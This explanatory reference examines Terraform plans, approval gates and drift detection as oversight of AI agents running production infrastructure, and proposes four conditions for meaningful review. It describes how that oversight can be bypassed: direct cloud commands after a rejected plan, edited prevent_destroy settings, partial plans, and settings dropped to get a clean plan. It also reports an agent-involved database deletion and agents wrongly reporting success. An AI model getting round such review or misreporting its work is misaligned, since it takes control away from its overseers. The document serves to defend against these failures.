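# Plan review and drift detection as oversight of AI agents that run production infrastructure

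## What are plans, applies and drift, and what would make their review meaningful?

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks, databases and access permissions in text files and letting a tool set them up to match. Before changing anything, the tool can print a plan that lists everything it would create, change or delete. Later it can report drift, which is any difference between the files and what is running.

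Engineers used plan review and drift detection to check one another's work before AI was involved. Agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling programming interfaces instead of only answering in text, now do some of the same work on production systems (the ones that real users depend on). Many organisations rely on these two features to keep a person in charge of what the agents do. Someone who approves a plan may really be deciding what happens to the company's database, or may only be adding their name to a log. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the tools work.

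### Configuration, state file and live infrastructure

The main example here is Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives its market share as 62% and distinguishes three representations of the same infrastructure. The declared configuration is the set of files that engineers write. The live infrastructure is what exists at the cloud provider at a given moment. The state file is Terraform's record of which live resources it manages and what they looked like when it last read them.

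A small online shop, for example, has six resources (Terraform's word for the items it manages) in its declared configuration: a private network, a subnet (a section of that network), a firewall group that admits web traffic on port 443, a database and two web servers. Five are already running. The second web server so far exists only as a description that someone has just added to the files because the first server is overloaded at busy hours.

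The state file is needed because the cloud provider doesn't use the names in the configuration. The first server is `web_1` in the shop's files, but the provider identifies it by an ID such as `i-0a41`. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the state file maps one to the other and stores a copy of each resource's attributes, along with the dependencies that determine the order of deletion. Early prototypes of Terraform used tags on cloud resources instead of a state file, but not every resource or provider supports tags.

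As a result, an ordinary Terraform run manages only what is in the state file. When the state file is empty, as in the first exercise of HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, Terraform plans to create every resource in the configuration. If the shop lost its state file, the next plan would list six resources to create, even though five of them were already serving customers.

### Plan and apply

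HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* breaks the making of a plan into three operations. Terraform reads the live resources to bring its record up to date, compares that record with the configuration, and lists the actions that would make the live resources match. None of this changes anything. For the shop, the output (a little simplified) looks like this:

```
  # aws_instance.web_2 will be created
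  + resource "aws_instance" "web_2" {
      + instance_type          = "t3.small"
      + vpc_security_group_ids = ["sg-0c17"]
      + id                     = (known after apply)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

A plus sign marks a new resource, a tilde marks an update in place, and a minus sign marks a deletion. The five resources that already match the files do not appear. A reviewer who expected one new server can quickly check the last line, and a "1 to destroy" there would be a reason to stop and read the lines above it. The plan covers only resources and their settings, so it doesn't show, for example, whether the database can handle connections from a second server.

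An apply carries out a plan. When an engineer runs `terraform apply` interactively, Terraform computes a plan, prints it and waits for the engineer to type "yes". In automated pipelines, one job usually saves the plan to a file, a person or a policy check (a rule written as code) accepts or rejects it, and a later job applies the file. Pipelines save the plan so that Terraform makes only the changes in it. HashiCorp notes that Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for approval, so the pipeline has to provide the approval gate, the point where a change waits for acceptance. Anyone with the credentials to run the apply step directly can bypass that gate.

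Once the shop's apply has finished, there are six resources in the files, six in the state file and six running. A new plan would show no changes.

Other tools work similarly, with some variations. Teams that use Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, often pair it with GitOps, in which a controller continually compares the live system with files in a version-controlled repository and can correct differences automatically. CloudFormation, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) tool for its own cloud, provides previews called "change sets" and a separate drift check. Pulumi lets engineers declare infrastructure in general-purpose programming languages such as Python or TypeScript, and can also preview changes.

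### Drift and reconciliation

A week later, the checkout page slows down in the middle of the night. The engineer on call needs to log in to the new server, but the firewall group allows only port 443. She opens the provider's web console and adds a rule that allows port 22, the usual port for remote login, from anywhere on the internet. She fixes the fault but leaves the port open, and the configuration files still describe a firewall with one rule.

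She made an out-of-band change, which means she changed live infrastructure directly instead of going through the declared configuration. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider and found several situations in which engineers sensibly bypass the configuration files: fixing an urgent incident, tuning performance by trial and error, and turning on temporary logging to debug a live system. Drift occurs because nobody copies the change back into the files afterwards.

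In the morning a scheduled job runs Terraform in its refresh-only mode, which compares the state file with the live resources and offers to update the record, nothing more. The report reads roughly as follows:

```
Note: Objects have changed outside of Terraform

  # aws_security_group.web has been changed
  ~ resource "aws_security_group" "web" {
      ~ ingress = [
          + { port = 22, from = "0.0.0.0/0" },
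            # (1 unchanged element hidden)
        ]
    }
```

The string `0.0.0.0/0` stands for every address on the internet. The report shows the new rule but not who added it or why.

Removing drift is called reconciliation, and it can go in either direction. The team can apply an ordinary plan, which in this case would show "1 to change" and close the port. Or it can add the new rule to the configuration, so that the files and the firewall agree again. Accepting the refresh-only plan does neither. In a similar case in HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift*, where someone swaps a server's firewall group by hand, the refresh-only apply updates the state file and leaves the configuration as it was. The next ordinary apply would still try to undo the manual change. So a colleague who wants to add a third server to the shop next month may get a plan with "1 to add, 1 to change", in which the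 change would close the port that someone else opened by hand.

Not every manual change appears in an ordinary plan. Khan, in *Discrepancy in terraform remote state file (S3)*, a thread on HashiCorp's user forum, described an added firewall rule that appeared in the refresh-only plan but not in the ordinary one. A reply said that firewall rules can be defined in several places in a configuration, so Terraform does not always treat an extra one as something to remove. The shop's files list the rules inside the firewall group, so its ordinary plan does pick up the difference. A server that someone launches by hand is even harder to find, because it has no entry in the state file to compare with.

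### What agents now do in operations

Agents take part in all of these steps. The best figure on how often they do, among those from people who don't sell the tools, covers only the writing of configuration. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected about 350,000 GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that touched infrastructure files. Before May 2025, agents contributed to fewer than 100 a month. In May 2026, they contributed to 8,057 out of roughly 35,400, or more than a fifth. Over the whole period, most of the agents' pull requests came from a developer's or a conventional bot's account and could be identified only by traces in individual commits. The count misses agents that leave no trace, so the true share is probably higher. However, the data cover only public repositories, and it is unknown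 how many of the proposed changes were applied to live infrastructure.

Agents can also run the tool itself. HashiCorp publishes a server that connects AI models to its hosted Terraform service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to outside software. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference* explains that an agent with a valid access token can start a run and read the resulting plan, but by default cannot apply it. If an operator sets one environment variable to "true", the agent can also apply runs, create plans that destroy everything in a workspace, and start runs that are approved automatically. HashiCorp advises customers to let agents propose changes but not decide whether to apply them. Whoever sets the variable and the token's permissions decides whether to follow that advice.

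Agents act most like the engineer with the firewall console when they respond to incidents. AWS sells an Ops Agent that investigates alarms and then proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps for reversing it. AWS says nothing runs without approval. Microsoft has a similar agent for its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a review mode, in which the agent asks before restarting a slow application, and an autonomous mode, in which it restarts the application and reports afterwards. Customers set the mode separately for each trigger or scheduled task. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can do anything that a person can do with Azure's command-line tool. Such a command changes the live infrastructure directly, without a Terraform plan, and if it alters something that the configuration describes, the result is drift.

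The only evidence on how often organisations let agents change production without a person's approval comes from surveys, none of them strong. In August 2026 the news outlet VentureBeat polled 140 self-selected readers and panel members. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 27% already allowed this for some low-risk agents, while 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Pulumi, which sells an agent, surveyed 510 engineers. Its *State of Agentic Infrastructure 2026* (2026) reports 19% allowing autonomous changes and another 62% allowing changes with approval. The exact shares are unreliable, but both surveys suggest that human approval is still the more usual arrangement, which makes the quality of that approval important. In VentureBeat's samples, the share of agent-using organisations that expected to keep human approval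 rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

### Four conditions for meaningful review

The yardstick that this reference applies to plans, approval gates and drift alarms has four conditions:

1. The reviewer can see the consequences of the change.
2. The reviewer has the time and the knowledge to judge them.
3. A refusal actually stops the change.
4. Someone notices when the live infrastructure departs from what the reviewer approved, and notices while it is still possible to undo the departure.

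Suppose an agent, rather than a colleague, wrote the description of the shop's second server. The plan fairly describes what will happen: one machine of a certain size will be created behind a certain firewall group. This helps only a reviewer who knows what the group `sg-0c17` lets through and has a few minutes to look it up. A reviewer who has forty such plans in the queue and doesn't know how the network fits together sees the same text but has no control over what the agent does.

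Rejecting a plan may not stop the change, even if the plan described it accurately. An agent that holds credentials for the cloud provider's own interface can still create the new server with a direct command, which plan review doesn't cover. The agent may do this without intending to evade review. If it was told to relieve the overloaded server and has two ways to do so, it may simply try the second when the first fails.

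The last condition applies to changes that get past review, and the time it allows for detecting them depends on the kind of change. Closing port 22 takes seconds whether the drift report arrives after an hour or a month, but within a month an intruder may have used the open port. Without a backup, a deleted database can't be restored, and even a prompt and accurate drift report can only show when it was lost.

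The same test applies to ordinary change review among human engineers, which often fails it too. The conditions do not require a person to review everything. A team may reasonably let an agent restart a test server unsupervised, since little can go wrong and the restart is easy to repeat. The conditions apply where an organisation claims that a person controls what the agent does. If one of them is not met, that claim is weaker than it looks, even if someone has approved every plan.

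The four conditions draw partly on published accounts of meaningful human control, a phrase that became common in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that a system is under such control when its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and its outcomes trace back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Their account covers the whole chain of design and use, while the four conditions concern single changes. But the conditions call for a reviewer with time and knowledge for the same reason that the account requires a person who understands the system: approval from someone who could not have understood the plan does not make its outcome traceable to such a person. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act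 is closer to practice. It requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system and detect anomalies. It does not require that they detect an anomaly early enough to reverse its effects. The fourth condition adds this requirement because some infrastructure changes are permanent.

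## What does a plan show the reviewer, and what does it leave out?

To review a change meaningfully, a reviewer must first be able to see its consequences. With Terraform, reviewers see them mostly in the plan. Terraform computes a plan mainly from the configuration files, the state file and what the cloud provider reports about the resources in the state file. The plan leaves out consequences that don't follow from these inputs.

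### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform uses plug-ins, also called providers, to translate between its own commands and each cloud's programming interface. It has to install the plug-ins named in the configuration before it can plan anything. It then reads the state file and requests the current settings of each resource listed there from the cloud. For the online shop, Terraform looks up server `i-0a41` in AWS because the state file contains that ID. It doesn't check AWS for other servers.

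After this refresh, Terraform compares the result with the declared configuration. HashiCorp's *Resource Behavior* reduces the comparison to four rules, which correspond to the signs at the left edge of a plan:

| Sign | When it appears | What the apply does |
|---|---|---|
| `+` | The resource is in the configuration, but the state file links it to no live resource | Creates it |
| `~` | A setting differs, and the cloud can change it on the existing resource | Updates it in place |
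| `-` | The resource is in the state file but no longer in the configuration | Deletes it |
| `-/+` | A setting differs, and the cloud cannot change it on the existing resource | Deletes it and creates a new one |

OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform, documents one more outcome, "forget". If an engineer adds a `removed` block for a resource to the configuration, OpenTofu drops the resource from the state file but leaves it running. Later plans won't include it, so plan review no longer covers it.

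Finally, Terraform works out the order of the actions. HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph* describes how Terraform builds a graph with a node for each resource and a connection wherever one resource refers to another. The shop's web servers refer to the subnet, so Terraform creates the subnet first. Deletions often need a different order, so Terraform splits each resource it will replace into two nodes, one for deletion and one for creation. It also adds any resource that appears only in the state file, then works through the graph, handling up to ten nodes at a time by default.

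The graph must not contain a cycle, in which two resources each need the other to exist first. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written configurations, includes a case in which GPT-5.4 wrote an encryption key and a log group that referred to each other. This made sense for security, but Terraform could not build it without an extra element in between. Errors of this kind appear before anyone has to review a plan.

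Whoever runs the command can also narrow the plan. The option `-target` restricts it to chosen resources and the ones they depend on, while `-refresh=false` skips the refresh. HashiCorp recommends `-target` only for exceptional situations, such as recovering from a mistake. It also warns that a plan without the refresh can be incomplete or incorrect, because Terraform then ignores changes made outside it. An agent may have an innocent reason to use either option, such as saving time on a large configuration. But the reviewer then needs to see the command as well as its output, because otherwise they may mistake a partial plan for a complete one. Computing a plan can also run code, since plug-ins and some data lookups execute programs on the machine that computes it.

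### A one-line edit that deletes a database

Suppose a security scanner reports that the shop's database stores its data unencrypted. An agent with the task of fixing the finding edits one line of the configuration and changes `storage_encrypted` from `false` to `true`. In the pull request this is a single word, and it looks like an improvement. AWS, however, can't encrypt the storage of an existing database in place. The plan, again a little simplified, looks like this:

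```
  # aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ endpoint          = "shop-db.c9x2.eu-west-1..." -> (known after apply)
      ~ id                = "db-7QXK" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (38 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

If someone approves this plan, Terraform will delete the database that holds the shop's orders and create an empty, encrypted one with otherwise the same settings. To catch this, the reviewer has to notice the words "must be replaced", the sign `-/+` and the comment "forces replacement", which marks the setting responsible. The plan doesn't mention the orders, because it describes the database's settings and not the data stored in it.

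The last line of the plan counts changes but doesn't show how much they matter. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, changing an input to a generator of random pet names forces Terraform to replace the generated name. That plan ends with the same summary: one to add, none to change, one to destroy. In automated pipelines, Terraform can also return a numerical code that tells a script whether a plan contains changes. The code is 2 for any plan with changes, whether the change is a new label on a server or the deletion of the order database.

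By default, Terraform deletes the old resource before it creates the new one. HashiCorp's *The lifecycle Meta-Argument* describes a setting, `create_before_destroy`, that reverses this order and can spare users an interruption when the resource is a web server. It wouldn't preserve the orders, because the new database would still start empty. To keep the data, the team would have to snapshot the old database, make an encrypted copy of the snapshot and restore a new database from the copy. Changing `false` to `true` does none of this. Another setting on the same page, `prevent_destroy`, makes Terraform refuse any plan that would delete the resource. It works only while the setting stays in the files, which the agent can edit.

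An engineer can't tell from the edit alone whether it will force a replacement, because the plug-in's developers decide that for each setting. HashiCorp's guide for those developers describes one marker for settings that always require a replacement and another for settings that require it only under conditions the developers define in code. Two edits that look alike in a pull request, such as a larger disk and a different encryption setting, can therefore have very different effects, and the difference first appears in the plan.

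A reviewer who searches only for "forces replacement" will miss deletions that come from renaming. Terraform identifies each resource by its address in the configuration, which includes a key from a list if the resource is one of several created from that list. A HashiCorp support article shows that Terraform updates a resource in place if one of its values changes but its key stays the same. If the key changes, the state file still has the old address while the configuration has only the new one. The plan then lists a deletion and a creation as separate entries, possibly many lines apart. An agent that tidies up the names in a configuration can cause this without changing any settings.

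Replacements are also harder for agents to carry out. In a small case study in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), prototype agents managing virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud succeeded more often at in-place changes, such as attaching a disk, than at changes that required re-creating the machine. Those agents ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. But a replacement still takes extra steps, and because Terraform by default deletes the old resource before creating the new one, an error halfway through can leave neither in place.

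### What the plan leaves out

The database plan contained enough information to reveal the problem. Some other plans omit the important fact or include it in a form the reviewer can't read.

Some values do not exist until Terraform applies the plan. When Terraform creates a server, the cloud assigns its ID and address, so the plan shows "(known after apply)" in their place. Cloud Posse, a company that publishes Terraform modules, explains that Terraform always asks for approval but does not always show exactly what it will do. This is usually harmless, since nobody needs to approve a particular ID. But in the machine-readable plan from HashiCorp's tutorial, the unknown values for a new server include whether it will have a public IP address. A reviewer who wants to know whether the server will be reachable from the internet has to check the subnet's settings instead. Scripts that read plans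 can miss the unknown values, because the section that lists planned values omits them, according to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*.

Terraform also hides values that an engineer has marked as sensitive, such as passwords. For the replacement in HashiCorp's tutorial, the printed plan shows "(sensitive value)" next to "forces replacement", so the reader learns that a hidden value is the reason for the deletion but not what changed. The saved plan file contains the value in plain text, so an organisation can either give reviewers the full file, including any passwords, or give them the printed plan without the sensitive values.

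A plan doesn't show resources outside the state file, even if the change affects them. Suppose an analyst at the shop once launched a small reporting server by hand, and it reads from the database every night. An agent now tightens the database's firewall group so that only the two web servers can connect. The plan accurately shows one update in place, but once the change is applied, the nightly report stops working. Yang and colleagues point out that Terraform's preview can't fully check a change that involves resources created outside the tool. A reviewer who already knew about the reporting server could object, but they couldn't learn about it from the plan.

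If the state file is wrong, Terraform correctly computes a plan for infrastructure that doesn't match what exists. The shop that lost its state file is a mild case, since its next plan would create all six resources again. A full state file combined with the wrong configuration is more dangerous. If an agent runs Terraform in a directory that has almost no configuration files and is connected by mistake to the production state, every production resource is in the state file but not in the configuration. By the rules above, the plan is then to delete all six. The plan would show these deletions, and a careful reviewer would stop it. A missing state file contributed to the deletion of the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while an agent was running Terraform.

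The cloud provider checks many of its own rules only when Terraform tries to create something. Account quotas are a simple example. In *Terraform Test error is unclear when you hit service quota*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, drewmullen1 describes a private network that AWS never built because the account had reached its limit for the region. Terraform's error message still told the user to delete the network by hand, which a reply called a clear bug. Other rules are technical. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that Azure requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region, but Terraform accepts a configuration that puts them in different ones.

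A plan lists changes to resources but doesn't show how they affect the software running on them. Resizing one of the shop's servers appears as `~`, an update in place, but AWS has to stop the machine to resize it, so customers on that server lose their connection for a few minutes. A plan can also miss faults that already exist, and report "no changes" while the shop is down. HashiCorp's *Forcing Re-creation of Resources* explains that if software crashes inside a virtual machine that is still running, Terraform typically can't detect the problem, because it manages only the machine as a whole.

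A plan can leave out deletions that follow from the ones it lists. AWS makes automatic backups of a database and deletes them along with the database unless it is configured to keep them. The backups are not resources in the shop's configuration, so the plan to encrypt the database doesn't list them. AWS can take a final snapshot before the deletion, but many configurations turn this off to make test databases easier to remove. In a replacement plan, that setting is probably among the "38 unchanged attributes hidden". A reviewer who approves the plan thinking yesterday's backup will still be available would also be approving the deletion of that backup.

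A team can close some of these gaps. It can look up the subnet settings or print the hidden attributes in a few minutes, and it can keep a list of servers it created by hand. But reviewers can't learn by reading about a rule the provider hasn't published, or how an application will behave after a machine restarts. Even a complete and accurate plan can become outdated while it waits for approval.

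### Previews in other tools

Kubernetes can check a proposed change against the live system more fully than Terraform can. In a server-side dry run, the engineer sends the change to the server that would normally accept it, which fills in default values, applies its validation and admission rules (checks that can reject or alter a request), and returns the result without storing it. A client-side dry run, which prints the change on the engineer's own computer, skips most of these checks. But even a server-side dry run doesn't run the parts of Kubernetes that act on a change after it is stored. A request to run ten copies of an application, each needing more memory than any machine has, can therefore pass the dry run, but when the change is actually submitted, the copies will wait indefinitely for a machine with enough memory.

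CloudFormation's change sets list each resource that would be added, modified or removed. For each modification, they also show whether the resource will be replaced or whether that depends on a value that isn't known yet. An ordinary change set compares the new template (CloudFormation's configuration file) with the last deployed one, not with the live resources, so it would not show that someone had opened port 22 by hand. In November 2025 AWS added drift-aware change sets, which compare the new template, the previous template and the live settings, so the reviewer can see when a deployment would overwrite a manual change. AWS also began checking for some likely causes of failure while it creates the change set, such as a name that another resource already uses.

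CloudFormation also returns to the previous configuration by default if a deployment fails. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Terraform has no built-in rollback, and that a failed apply can leave some resources created and others not. Someone then has to manually sort out a combination of resources that no reviewer saw in a plan or approved.

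Pulumi has to run the engineer's program to find out which resources it declares. The preview then compares those resources with Pulumi's own record, which it doesn't check against the cloud unless the engineer asks for a refresh. Code that depends on a value not yet known doesn't run during the preview. Any resources that code would create are missing from the preview, whereas Terraform would at least list a resource whose settings are unknown.

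Pulumi programs use ordinary programming languages, which could catch some errors before any preview. Weichselbaum (2025), in *Mitigating Runtime Errors in Infrastructure as Code Programs Using Static Type Analysis*, studied 1,023 Pulumi repositories and found that the most common plug-ins often ignore the lists of permitted values that cloud providers publish. Up to 49% of the repositories for AWS would benefit if the plug-ins used those lists. That figure counts repositories that could use the extra check, whether or not they contain an error. Rules in which one setting restricts another are harder to check, because neither the cloud interfaces nor Pulumi's languages have a built-in way to express them.

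### How often clean plans fail

Qiu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what goes wrong after a plan. They collected Terraform projects for Azure from GitHub, about 6,000 after filtering, and compiled them into plans. Their tool, Zodiac, used patterns in these plans to derive thousands of possible rules, such as "two connected networks must not use overlapping addresses". To test a rule, it deployed two nearly identical configurations and kept the rule only if the one that followed it succeeded and the one that broke it failed. This left 510 rules, and 85 of the repositories they checked (2.0%) broke at least one.

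The 2.0% probably underestimates how many configurations would fail, because it covers only these 510 rules and 52 types of resource, and leaves out quotas and anything else that depends on a particular account. But some public repositories are exercises that nobody deployed, which makes them a poor guide to production. The rules also caught errors in four usage examples in the official documentation of Terraform's Azure plug-in, which the developers then fixed.

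In the same experiments, about 75% of the configurations that Zodiac had broken on purpose failed when Terraform sent the request to create the resource. Another 9% failed the plug-ins' own checks, which ran during deployment, too late to help a reviewer. In 2.4% of cases, the deployment appeared to succeed but the result didn't match the configuration, typically because one new resource had overridden another. Because these test cases were deliberately broken, the percentages don't indicate how often an ordinary apply fails. Terraform's own validation command flagged only about 12% of a sample of some 500 broken configurations, and mostly for unrelated reasons.

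A late failure can take a lot of work to repair. When two networks turn out to have overlapping addresses, Azure has already created both and usually doesn't support changing their addresses directly. The team has to delete the networks and everything in them, then re-create it all. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a violation could force the re-creation of up to about seven types of resource, averaged over the rules. The fix can also break another rule. One of the faulty documentation examples used the wrong class of IP address for a gateway, and correcting only the class would have caused a second failure, because the new class didn't support the example's method of assigning addresses. If an agent makes such repairs during a deployment, each one is a new change with a new plan, and approval of the first plan doesn't cover it.

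First drafts by AI models fail far more often. Zhang and colleagues gave six models 153 tasks that required writing CloudFormation templates, then deployed the templates on AWS. Of those with correct syntax, 42.7% failed to deploy. They had passed a linter, a program that checks a file without contacting the cloud, but had not been tested with a change set, so the figure overstates how many faulty templates would pass a real preview. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they improved greatly with feedback. Claude 3.5 succeeded on 30.2% of first attempts and reached 98% when it could use the error messages to revise up to 25 times. An agent that can deploy repeatedly will therefore get most templates to work, but it learns from failed deployments, which are acceptable in a test account and much less so in production. Zhang and colleagues chose CloudFormation partly because cleaning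 up after hundreds of failed Terraform deployments would have been impractical. They suggest that this may also be why earlier Terraform benchmarks did not deploy anything.

Benchmarks of AI-written Terraform from 2026 still stop at the plan. *TerraProbe* (2026) tested 96 repairs that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, made to configurations with security problems. Of these, 87 passed Terraform's validation command but only 38 produced a plan. Planning is a much stricter test than validation, so a team that requires a successful plan will stop many faulty repairs before they reach a person. Neither this study nor *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* measured how many of the successful plans would have applied without failing, and that rate is unknown for Terraform written by current agents.

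The best models may write configurations that usually plan without an error, but that doesn't show whether the plan is a good idea. A post on tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, gives the example of a firewall that opens port 22 to the whole internet. Terraform plans it without an error because the configuration is valid. Similarly, 80 of the 96 repairs in TerraProbe removed the security finding they were meant to fix, but only 10 of the resulting configurations passed all of the scanner's checks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only about a quarter of the templates matched what the user had asked for.

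A successful plan is even weaker evidence when the model was trying to produce one. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) instructed the model to write a file that Terraform's planning step would accept and to "favor a plan-clean configuration over completeness". A second set of instructions, for configurations that failed, told it to drop unsupported settings. This is a reasonable way to get working code, but a setting that the model drops to make the plan succeed, such as one that keeps a database's backups, leaves no trace in the plan. The reviewer will notice the omission only if they already know the setting should be there.

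## What if the infrastructure changes between approval and apply?

Terraform computes a plan from its most recent reading of the live infrastructure. If the plan waits several hours for a reviewer, other people or agents may change the infrastructure and make the plan stale.

Suppose the shop's second web server is running well, and an agent proposes to delete the first, which is older and slower. At 10:00 Terraform computes a plan with one deletion. At 11:00 the second server develops a disk fault, and the on-call engineer stops it in the provider's web console. At 14:00 a reviewer who hasn't heard about the fault approves the plan, and the apply deletes the only web server that still works. The plan was accurate, and approving it at 10:00 would have been reasonable.

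### How Terraform checks a saved plan

Terraform refuses to apply some stale plans. Each version of the state file has a "lineage", an ID that stays the same for the life of that state, and a "serial", a number that rises with every new version. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform copies both values into a saved plan. At apply, it fetches the latest state file and compares its values with those in the plan. If the serial has changed, Terraform stops and reports that the saved plan is stale.

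If the agent's plan has serial 41 and a colleague applies a new label to the database, the state's serial rises to 42. Terraform will then refuse to apply the agent's plan, even though the label has nothing to do with the web servers. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, the company's hosted service discards a saved plan as soon as another run changes the state, without waiting for the apply.

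State locking keeps others from writing to the state file while a Terraform command that could write to it is running. The lock lasts only as long as the command, so it doesn't cover the hours in which a plan waits for approval. HashiCorp's *State Locking* adds that some storage systems for state files don't support locks, and that a user can turn locking off with a command-line option.

Neither safeguard checks the live infrastructure. The engineer who stopped the second server never touched the state file, so the serial is still 41 and no lock blocks her or the agent. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a document for developers, explains that during the apply, Terraform has the plug-in plan each change again with the values that were unknown before, and requires everything already known to stay the same. The plug-in works from the most recent read of the live resource,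 and the document describes no new read at this point. The cloud provider may still reject a request that has become impossible, such as resizing a deleted server, but the request to delete the first web server is still valid.

### Approving one plan and applying another

Many pipelines never apply the plan that the reviewer saw. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes a common arrangement in which Terraform computes a throwaway plan for each pull request, then computes and applies a new plan after the merge. Terraform also computes a new plan when someone runs `terraform apply` without a plan file. It normally prompts for approval before applying that plan, but HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* documents an `-auto-approve` option that skips the prompt. HashiCorp warns that if the infrastructure has drifted, using this option may let Terraform make changes that nobody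 had a chance to review.

Applying the saved plan and generating a new one fail in different ways. Suppose the engineer on call opened port 22 just after a reviewer approved the plan for a third web server. The saved plan would add the server and leave the port open. A new plan would also close the port, possibly while she still needed it. The saved plan limits the apply to actions that a person approved, but the reasons for approving them may no longer hold. The new plan accounts for the open port, but if the pipeline applies it automatically, nobody has approved closing the port.

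A saved plan is the better starting point for changes by agents, because it at least fixes in advance what the agent may do. If a new plan is generated after approval instead, HashiCorp advises re-checking it before applying, which amounts to a second approval.

### How likely is a change during the wait?

A simple model gives an idea of the risk. Suppose relevant changes, meaning those that would alter the effect of the plan or the reviewer's decision, arrive at an average rate of r per hour, and approval takes t hours. Divide the wait into n short intervals. Each contains a change with a probability of about rt/n, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt). The chance that at least one relevant change has happened is therefore

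1 − e^(−rt).

With one relevant change every two hours (r = 0.5) and a four-hour wait, rt is 2 and the chance is about 86%.

| Time until apply | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12% | 39% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 86% | over 99.9% |

These rates are illustrative, not measured. The model also assumes that changes arrive independently and at a constant rate, but real changes come in bursts, for example during a release or an incident. If the bursts are unrelated to the timing of approvals, the formula overstates the risk, because many changes fall within the same few waits and leave the others unaffected. But if reviewers are slowest during the bursts, the formula can understate the risk.

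Running many agents in parallel raises r because their rates add up. Ten agents that each make one relevant change every 20 hours produce r = 0.5, and forty produce r = 2. Agents add less to r for a given plan when they work on separate systems, and more when several are sent to fix the same incident. Automatic reconciliation also contributes changes.

Figures on overlapping work by agents come mostly from application code. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests overlapped in time with others. When the study re-merged 747 pairs of pull requests, it found text conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. Git reports such conflicts, but live infrastructure often has no equivalent warning.

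*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) records a case of this on a Kubernetes cluster. One agent had to find and repair every application that was running a faulty version. Another had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, to take a small share of the traffic at the next release. The first agent listed the faulty applications before the copy existed. The second read the application's version before the first had repaired it, so it copied the faulty version. Both reported success. The copy was not yet running, so it raised no alarm and would have failed only once it received customers' traffic. The whole sequence took about eight seconds, with no approval step to lengthen it.

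### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On 19–20 October 2025, a stale plan took down DynamoDB, AWS's hosted database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Conventional software wrote and applied the plans, which were not Terraform plans. No AI agent or human approver was involved.

DynamoDB's customers connect to it by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into the numerical addresses of load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly produced a new plan for which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, ran independently in separate zones and wrote the plans into DNS. The failure went as follows:

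1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan already in force. It made this check only once, before it started writing.
2. The Enactor fell far behind, because it had to retry its updates for several of the service's names.
3. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached the main regional name and wrote its old plan over the newer one.
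5. The clean-up deleted that old plan as obsolete, although it was now in force. This left the DNS record for the main name empty.
6. The missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another one, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained the second and sixth steps in a talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each name had a lock so that only one Enactor could update it at a time. The delayed Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and waited before each retry. The repair failed because every update also had to save a pointer to the previous plan, so that engineers could return to it, and that plan was gone.

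The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the record at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m. Problems continued in AWS's service for renting virtual servers, which uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. Existing virtual servers kept running, but new ones failed to start or had connection problems until 1:50 p.m. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began. Gremlin's *Reliability lessons from the 2025 AWS DynamoDB outage* cites over 17 million outage reports and names Snapchat, Roblox, Reddit and Venmo among the companies affected. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault.

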